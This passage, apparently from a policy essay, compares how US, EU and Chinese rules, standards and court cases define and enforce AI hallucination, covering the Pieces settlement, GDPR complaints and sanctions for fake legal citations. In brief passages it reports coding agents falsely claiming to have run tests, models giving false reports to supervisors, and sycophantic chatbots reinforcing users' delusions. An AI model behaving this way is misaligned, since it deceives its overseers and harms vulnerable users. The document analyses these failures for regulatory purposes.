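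| Tutorials or other help for users | Scores for accuracy or honesty on ambiguous and straightforward questions |
| A way for users to report outputs that violate the principles | Features that make the model cite its sources |

The list on the left doesn't require any test of truthfulness. Documents that describe a model often include benchmark scores, but the memo doesn't specify a benchmark, a formula or a passing score, so a supplier could report whichever hallucination rate looked best. Comparing ambiguous with straightforward questions could show whether a model becomes more cautious when the evidence is poor, but the comparison is unfortunately optional.

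User reports are a weak substitute for a test, because users tend not to notice the plausible errors that mislead them.

Agencies can enforce the rules through their contracts. Vought tells them to make the relevant requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, and they can terminate a contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. A supplier wouldn't normally lose its contract over a single false answer, which seems sensible for a technology that makes occasional mistakes. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) has since issued a letter on its own purchases, stating that agencies "must enforce" the two principles.

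The memo doesn't apply to national security systems, although it encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable. Agencies don't have to apply it to models they get under free, open-source licences, but they should still check whether those models follow the principles. It also doesn't cover chatbots that contractors choose to use for their own administrative work. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

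### Accuracy in the EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to maintain it throughout their use. The instructions from the companies that provide these systems must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The Act doesn't define accuracy or set a minimum, though it asks the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

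Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its purpose. Systems that help judges research the law are on the list, for example, so a judge's research tool that invented a precedent would raise a question under Article 15. A general chat assistant that gave the same invented precedent to a curious student normally wouldn't. The risk to the student is smaller, so the distinction makes sense, but it leaves most ordinary conversations with chatbots outside the article. (Data-protection law has a separate duty to keep personal data accurate, which has led to complaints about chatbots.)

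Even when Article 15 covers a system, the declared accuracy may not reflect the system's false statements. Software that grades exams, for example, is also high-risk. Suppose it gives the right grade to 97% of essays but justifies some grades with quotations that the students never wrote. The provider could declare an accuracy of 97% and give no figure for the invented quotations. Researchers on summarisation would call those quotations hallucinations. The accuracy requirement is broad enough to include them, so the problem is the choice of metric.

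Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the supporting technical standards weren't ready. The proposal concerned the timetable and did not add a measure of false statements.

### Hallucination in the EU's Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chat assistants. They took effect in August 2025, and the Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them a year later. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show they comply by following a voluntary code or by other means.

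The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists a tendency to "hallucinate" among model behaviours that could contribute to a "systemic risk", meaning harm on a very large scale. The same item mentions producing misinformation and obscuring the sources of information. The chapter doesn't define hallucination or set a limit on how often it can occur.

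The code also doesn't include hallucination among the four risks that these developers must assess in every case, which are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer would need to consider hallucination if it might contribute to one of these risks, for example if a model gave false reports to the people supervising it. Factual errors such as wrong birthdays, occurring at an ordinary rate, wouldn't qualify.

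The chapter also applies to few companies. Its drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The drafters warned that this threshold might soon include too many models or otherwise become outdated.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects leading developers to test their models. The chapter doesn't include a test for hallucination, which is understandable because it deals with catastrophes and most false answers are not catastrophic.

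### Chinese rules and international standards

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies that serve the public to take effective steps to improve the accuracy and reliability of generated content. An earlier draft had required the content itself to be true and accurate. The final requirement is easier to meet, because a company can comply even if its model sometimes invents things.

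TC260-003, a Chinese technical document from February 2024, comes closer to providing a test. It formed the basis of a national standard, GB/T 45654, published in 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, including content that is inaccurate because it seriously conflicts with scientific common sense or mainstream understanding. This is a narrower reference point than all the facts about the world, so a tester who knew the science would flag a claim that people use only 10% of their brains, but perhaps not a wrong middle name in a biography.

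The document calls for companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 20 for most kinds of risk, including inaccuracy. When people check the answers to a random sample of 1,000, at least 90% must pass. Questions about inaccuracy could make up just 1% of the smallest permitted bank, so a model could get them all wrong and still pass comfortably. The definition of inaccuracy covers at least some factual hallucinations, but the overall pass rate provides almost no information about them.

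International standards have offered less guidance on hallucination. ISO/IEC 22989, the standard vocabulary for AI, had no entry for the term when it appeared in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. An organisation can seek certification under this standard, but the certificate shows that the organisation has a system for managing risks, not that its model has a low hallucination rate.

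### The texts compared

| Text | Word used | Reference | Must the output be confident? | Test or metric | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 600-1 (2024) | Confabulation | The world, the input or earlier statements | Only for false content | A check of citations, but no metric | Nobody (voluntary) |
| US purchasing memo (2025) | Truthful | Apparently the world | No | None required | Federal agencies, and suppliers through contracts |
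| AI Act, Article 15 (2024) | Accuracy | Not stated | No | The provider declares its own metric | Providers of high-risk systems |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Hallucinate | Not stated | Not stated | None for hallucination | Nobody (voluntary) |
| China's Interim Measures (2023) | Accuracy and reliability | Not stated | No | None | Companies that offer generative AI to the public |
| TC260-003 (2024) | Inaccurate content | Scientific common sense and mainstream understanding | No | A question bank with a 90% pass rate | Nobody directly (technical guidance) |
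| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | No entry | – | – | – | Nobody (voluntary) |

The most detailed definition of hallucination is in a voluntary guide, while the binding texts use broader words such as "truthful" and "accuracy". Broad wording avoids some of the arguments about what hallucination means and covers errors that a narrow definition would exclude. But a broad duty needs a specific test, and none of the binding texts includes one.

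### Failures that the texts leave unmeasured

The next table compares NIST's guide with the US purchasing memo. The third column covers only the 18 actions that NIST labels "confabulation" and shows whether any of them involves checking specifically for that failure.

| Failure | Within NIST's definition? | Specific NIST action? | Within the memo's duty of truthfulness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented journal article | Yes | Yes | Yes |
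| A summary that omits an allergy | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| A true detail that the source doesn't contain | Unclear | No | No |
| A true sentence repeated forty times | Unclear | No | No |
| Two ages for one patient | Yes | No | Yes |
| An agent's false report that it ran some tests | Yes | No | Unclear |
| A correct answer with unjustified certainty | No | No | Yes |

**Omissions** need both a clearer definition and a test. A summary can't fairly be penalised for everything it leaves out, so someone has to decide in advance which facts it must include. For the hospital, these would certainly include allergies. A tester could then report the share of required facts that appear in the summaries, much as some image captioning researchers report recall alongside CHAIR.

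Whether to count true information that is not in the source as an error is more a question of policy than of measurement. None of these texts needs to settle it for everyone, but each organisation should state its choice before it starts counting hallucinations.

Loops hardly need a legal definition, since they are easy to detect, but they still need a count separate from false statements.

The gap for agents seems the most serious and one of the easiest to close. If an agent falsely reports that a program passed its tests, someone could release a faulty program. NIST's definition covers such a report if the agent sounds confident. The US memo is less clear, because a person who asks an agent to repair a program may not be asking for "factual information or analysis". A tester could check the agent's report against the computer's log, but neither text suggests this.

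## Which failures regulators and courts have acted on

In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General settled a case about an advertised hallucination rate. The settlement doesn't define hallucination, and no definition was needed because Texas law forbids deceptive advertising of any kind. Most enforcement since then has also relied on general duties, such as keeping personal data accurate or checking a court filing before signing it.

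### The rate that Pieces advertised

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company put its "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and its "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. The two limits are equal.

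Neither figure means much unless a hospital knows whether Pieces counted an omitted allergy as a hallucination, who decided which errors were severe, and whether the rate was per 100,000 summaries or per 100,000 of something else. Pieces had announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate is per summary, fewer than 54 in 5.4 million would contain a severe hallucination. If it is per statement, and each summary has about 20 statements, the same number of summaries could contain nearly 1,080 severe hallucinations.

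A rate this low is also hard to demonstrate. Suppose a company checks *n* randomly chosen summaries and finds no severe hallucinations. It can be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r* only if

(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For a rate of 1 in 100,000, *n* is about 300,000. At five minutes per summary, that is 25,000 hours of work for people who can read medical records. A company could use software to check the summaries, but then the result would depend on how many errors the software missed.

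The Texas Attorney General's office alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. Its press release calls the advertised figure an "error rate or 'severe hallucination rate'", treating the two as the same. An error rate would normally include minor mistakes and perhaps omissions, so the office described the statistic loosely too. The settlement lacks a definition, but Privacy World (2024), a blog on data law, supplied one: "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". This is almost word for word NIST's short definition of confabulation, and it wouldn't cover an omitted allergy.

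Pieces denied any wrongdoing and paid no penalty, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation. But if it advertises a metric like this one, it must now explain what the metric means and how the company calculates it. It must also tell customers more clearly how to use its products and how those products could cause harm. Pieces complained that the press release misrepresented the agreement and pointed out, fairly, that the industry had no common way of classifying the risk of hallucinations.

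The remedy seems good because it lets Pieces choose its own definition but also lets hospitals see it. Its main limitation is that it binds only Pieces. Other sellers have to disclose the same details only if another rule or agreement requires it.

### Medical scribes and transcription

The settlement governs what Pieces claims about its software, not how accurate the software must be. Medical device rules could set a standard for accuracy, but they don't cover every program that writes medical notes. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes administrative software and some record-keeping software from the definition of a medical device. The maker of a program that only drafts notes for a doctor to check can therefore reasonably argue that it is exempt from review by the FDA, which regulates medical devices, though the argument is weaker for a program that recommends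 treatment. The exclusion depends on what the software is for, so it doesn't define hallucination or set a maximum rate.

NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes treats software that summarises a consultation with generative AI as likely to be a medical device, and software that only transcribes as less likely to be one. The risk of invented content makes this distinction harder to justify, because Whisper invented whole sentences while only transcribing, and an invented symptom in a patient's notes is equally dangerous whichever step produced it.

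### False personal data

The GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data (Article 5(1)(d)). The privacy group noyb has brought two complaints against OpenAI that rely on this requirement.

In April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian regulator that OpenAI would not correct a public figure's date of birth, which ChatGPT had got wrong (Fortune, 2024). It later complained to the Norwegian regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as having murdered two of his children and tried to murder a third (noyb, 2025).

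The accuracy principle applies whatever caused the error. The claim that Holmen killed his children is equally inaccurate personal data whether ChatGPT invented it, copied it from a malicious web page or confused him with someone else. Hedging might not help either, since saying that he "may have" killed them is hardly accurate. But the principle covers only information about identifiable living people. It doesn't apply to a wrong year for the *Titanic* or to most invented journal articles, though it might cover an invented article attributed to a real researcher.

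Deciding what OpenAI should do about such an error is harder. noyb wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, noyb also argues that the false information may remain in the training data even though ChatGPT no longer repeats it. That is possible if the model copied the story from its training data, but if the model made it up, the training data may contain nothing to delete. So the cause of the error matters when a regulator chooses a remedy, though not when it decides whether the data is accurate.

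OpenAI responded that the complaint was about an older version of ChatGPT and that online search had since improved its accuracy. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, noyb agrees that ChatGPT stopped producing the story about Holmen after it began searching for information about people. Searching can keep a model from inventing missing information, but the search results for other people may be wrong or empty.

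Applying the accuracy principle doesn't require agreement on what a hallucination is, but the Holmen complaint was still pending in late November 2026, 20 months after it was filed, according to noyb's page on the case. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is now the lead authority. There appears to be no published decision on the Austrian complaint either.

### Invented citations in court

Courts have acted much faster against lawyers who cite cases that don't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers in New York filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". Appeals courts now quote that line, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). The words "existing law" come from Rule 11 of the US federal rules for civil cases, under which a lawyer who signs a filing certifies,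 after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. The rule is much older than chatbots, and Castel could apply it without deciding what "hallucination" means.

Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, describes several of the best-known rulings:

| Ruling | What the court objected to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York, 2023 | Invented cases and misleading statements to the court | $5,000 penalty |
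| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado, 2023 | The lawyer found the problem, didn't alert the court and blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, 2025–26 | A "correction" that deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law | $110,204.38 in total |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, 2026 | False material and a lack of openness about it | $2,500 |
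| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, 2026 | A motion to correct the errors that didn't disclose the use of AI | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension |

One of the two appeals courts wrote that more openness would probably have led to lighter sanctions, and the other wrote that it might have. The sanction amounts are therefore a poor guide to how serious the original errors were.

A lawyer can also break the rules without using AI. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two nonexistent cases in a brief. The lawyer admitted that she hadn't checked enough but denied using generative AI to write that section. The court removed the citations and the arguments they supported, and referred her for possible discipline. It did not determine where the citations came from, because lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI.

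Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) notes that an AI incident tracker nevertheless included this case and listed generative AI as the system involved. The tracker's category depends on a cause the court did not need to establish.

That is a practical advantage for the court, since people don't always know they have used a language model. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior Crown prosecutor who cited an imaginary precedent in the High Court in England. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search.

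Some courts have added more specific rules. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions one US state's new requirement to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The Fifth Circuit considered making lawyers certify how they had used AI but decided against it. The Ninth Circuit required certification for two years, but only from the firm in *Lnu*.

### What Charlotin's database counts

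Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of these cases. It contained about 712 cases in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

These are decisions by courts and tribunals, and many involve no sanction. A decision qualifies if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he calls a judgement call. The database isn't meant to list every fake citation.

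Vaquill AI analysed the 1,492 American entries in October 2026. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyer entries recorded a professional sanction. About four in five of the lawyer entries (466) didn't identify the AI tool, so the total can't show which products generate the most fake cases. It isn't a hallucination rate either, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants wrote with AI.

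Hallucinations may be becoming less common in court cases. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem in court.

The real decline is probably smaller, because Charlotin adds many decisions to the database late. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026. The database had about 712 at the end of 2025, so he must have added more than 200 older decisions afterwards. The figures for the latest quarters will probably grow too.

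### Real cases that lawyers misread

Charlotin's database has separate labels for fabricated material, false quotations and misrepresented authorities. A misrepresented authority is a real case that doesn't support the claim it is cited for. In the terms used for summaries, the brief is unfaithful to its source.

The 50 most recent decisions in the database in early May 2026 had these labels:

| Labels | Decisions |
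|---|---|
| Fabricated material only | 27 |
| Fabricated material along with false quotations or misrepresented authorities | 15 |
| False quotations or misrepresented authorities only | 6 |
| No label | 2 |

Of the 50 decisions, 42 involved something invented, while the court objected solely to the treatment of real material in only six. Inventions may be more common than misreadings, but they are also much easier to find. Hicks says a lookup tool can compare citations with more than 18 million in a free database and flag the ones that are missing, whereas finding a misstated case takes "a careful read". The 15 decisions that involved both faults could be cases where an invented citation made a judge or opponent suspicious enough to read the real ones, but a careless brief could also easily contain both.

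Tests in which researchers read the answers provide better evidence. The UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve real documents before they answer. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it, so a tool could cite only real cases and still have a high hallucination rate.

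Judges have noticed that hallucinations in court filings are changing. The Fifth Circuit wrote in February 2026 that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes or statements of la[w]" (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). In November, a Delaware court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 in a case that *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) identifies as *Leiske v. Kidd*. The lawyer, who Brinsa says chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI, had learned that quotations in his brief didn't exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases, all of which were real.

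Some lawyers think courts now overreact. A writer for Above the Law, a legal news site, argues that misquoting real cases almost never led to a sanction before ChatGPT, and that attention to AI has made judges too quick to punish. It would be odd to punish a misquotation more severely just because software produced it, but judges may have been lenient before because such errors were rare and took work to make. A model can produce a page of them in seconds, and the opposing lawyer still has to read every case.

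Fabricated citations seem to draw attention away from misread ones because a misreading takes more work to check. A legal definition of hallucination wouldn't change that, and Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already covers both faults.

### "Delusional outputs"

In a letter dated 9 December 2025, US state and territorial Attorneys General (2025) demanded that 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, act on "sycophantic and delusional outputs". A sycophantic output flatters or agrees with users to win their approval. The letter defines a "delusional output" broadly, as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", and the term includes "anthropomorphic outputs".

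In most of the letter's examples, the user is the one with a delusion in the psychiatric sense. The attorneys general link chatbots to suicides, a murder-suicide and hospital admissions for psychosis. In one conversation, a chatbot reassured a user that "Crazy people don't ask 'Am I crazy'". That sentence can do harm by encouraging someone to trust a false belief, but a test of factual recall would not detect it.

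But the definition also includes any wrong birthday or arithmetic mistake, because it sets no minimum severity and doesn't require the error to be stated confidently. It may also include a story character's claim to be human, since the letter makes no exception for fiction that a user has requested.

This matters for the 16 safeguards that the attorneys general demanded. Some apply only to dangerous or potentially harmful outputs, such as the demand that a company recall a product if it can't stop the dangerous ones. Others, such as a public log of incidents and corrective measures, have no such limit. Read literally, the demand for a log would require a company to record arithmetic errors like "17 × 24 = 418". The attorneys general surely don't want that, and a log of millions of trivial errors would make the dangerous conversations harder to find.

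The letter is based on existing legal duties to warn users of risks, avoid selling defective products, refrain from deceptive practices and protect children's privacy online. It isn't a law, so the loose definition doesn't make anyone liable. In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character Technologies, one of the 13 companies, under its consumer-protection and privacy laws. That case, too, is mainly about danger to children rather than the accuracy of the company's chatbots.

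### A proposed exemption for hallucinations

Federal officials have considered using the word to limit enforcement. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a national ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, published a draft policy on the accuracy of AI. In the draft, the FTC took the position that hallucinations do not "in and of themselves raise issues under Section 5", which contains the ban. It reasoned that they result from technological and resource limits, not from a decision to pursue goals that users wouldn't expect.

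The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and 20 counterparts objected to the draft, warning that hallucinations might eventually become avoidable results of developers' design choices. To some extent they already are, since OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini, largely because it declined many more questions. Releasing a model that nearly always guesses is therefore a design choice, even if no available model could avoid every error.

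The FTC is right that a single false answer doesn't show that a company deceived its customers. The exemption also wouldn't obviously protect a company that advertised a false hallucination rate, because the deception would be in the advertisement. Borderline cases are harder. If a programming agent falsely reports that it ran some tests, one official might classify this as a hallucination and exempt it, while another might follow OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 and call it deception. The draft describes hallucinations as inaccurate outputs, which doesn't settle the question. A vague term can still be useful in a duty, because a court can work out its limits from the harm in each case, but in an exemption it gives companies a reason to apply the term to as many failures as possible.

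### Whether the law needs a definition

With a statutory definition, companies would know in advance what to measure, and officials could compare the results. Supporters of outcome-based duties reply that the law doesn't need a technical term to deal with a deceived hospital or a defamed man.

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer, Jake Moffatt, C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, because the airline's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada had provided no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal didn't need any to reach its decision. If the tribunal had first had to establish that the error was a hallucination, Air Canada could have argued that the chatbot was following a badly written script.

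Duties based on outcomes work less well when nobody can show an injury. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The journalist discovered that the accusation was invented and didn't publish it. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader, given OpenAI's warnings, wouldn't have taken the output as fact, and partly because Walters had suffered no damage. The result seems fair to OpenAI on those facts. But if most readers don't check, many small falsehoods will go uncorrected and nobody will bring a claim over them.

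In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell use "careless speech" for answers that seem confident and helpful but contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. They worry that such answers will gradually damage science, education and shared knowledge. They find that existing European duties to tell the truth are limited, mostly to particular professions, institutions and kinds of service. They therefore propose a legal duty on providers to build models that give truthful answers, with open and democratic processes for deciding how.

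The misread precedent is a good example of careless speech. It looks like ordinary legal writing, and later briefs may repeat the error if nobody notices it. Holmen's case is different because the falsehood was dramatic and had an identifiable victim, whom existing law already protects. The proposal would add most to existing law where a falsehood has no such victim, as when thousands of students read a wrong account of a battle.

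That is also where it would be hardest to enforce. A tribunal could look at what Air Canada's chatbot wrote to one customer, but a regulator enforcing a general duty of truth would have to judge a model's output as a whole. It would need a sample of questions, reference answers and a rule for scoring abstentions, and the measured hallucination rate would depend heavily on those choices. The regulator would therefore still need technical definitions, although an agency could put them in guidance and revise them as models change.

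In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), Zihao Li, Weiwei Yi and Jiahong Chen argue that accuracy is too narrow a target. Fluent output can pass a fact check and still mislead people, for example by being ambiguous, reinforcing a bias or pushing many users towards the same view. Li, Yi and Chen want regulators to consider unstable knowledge, how output misdirects individual users, and its effects on society. They find that the GDPR and the AI Act do not address these problems well.

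The conversations in the attorneys general's letter support its diagnosis. A perfectly accurate chatbot could still encourage a user's delusion with leading questions and praise. But that doesn't mean regulators should widen the meaning of "hallucination" to include such harms. The attorneys general already had a clearer word, "sycophantic", for much of what worried them, and their very broad definition of "delusional" added little beyond factual errors such as wrong birthdays. Separate names are more useful because a company needs different tests for flattery and for false dates.

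Judging by these cases, the argument for outcome-based duties is stronger in individual disputes. Texas, the Nebraska court and the Canadian tribunal acted without a definition of hallucination, and the GDPR complaints don't depend on one. Legislators would need one if they set a maximum rate or exempted hallucinations from liability. For advertised rates, they could extend the approach of the Pieces settlement and require every seller to publish its reference, denominator, and rules for confidence and severity. A hospital could then check whether a rate of 1 in 100,000 includes omitted allergies and, if it doesn't, ask for a separate figure before buying the software.
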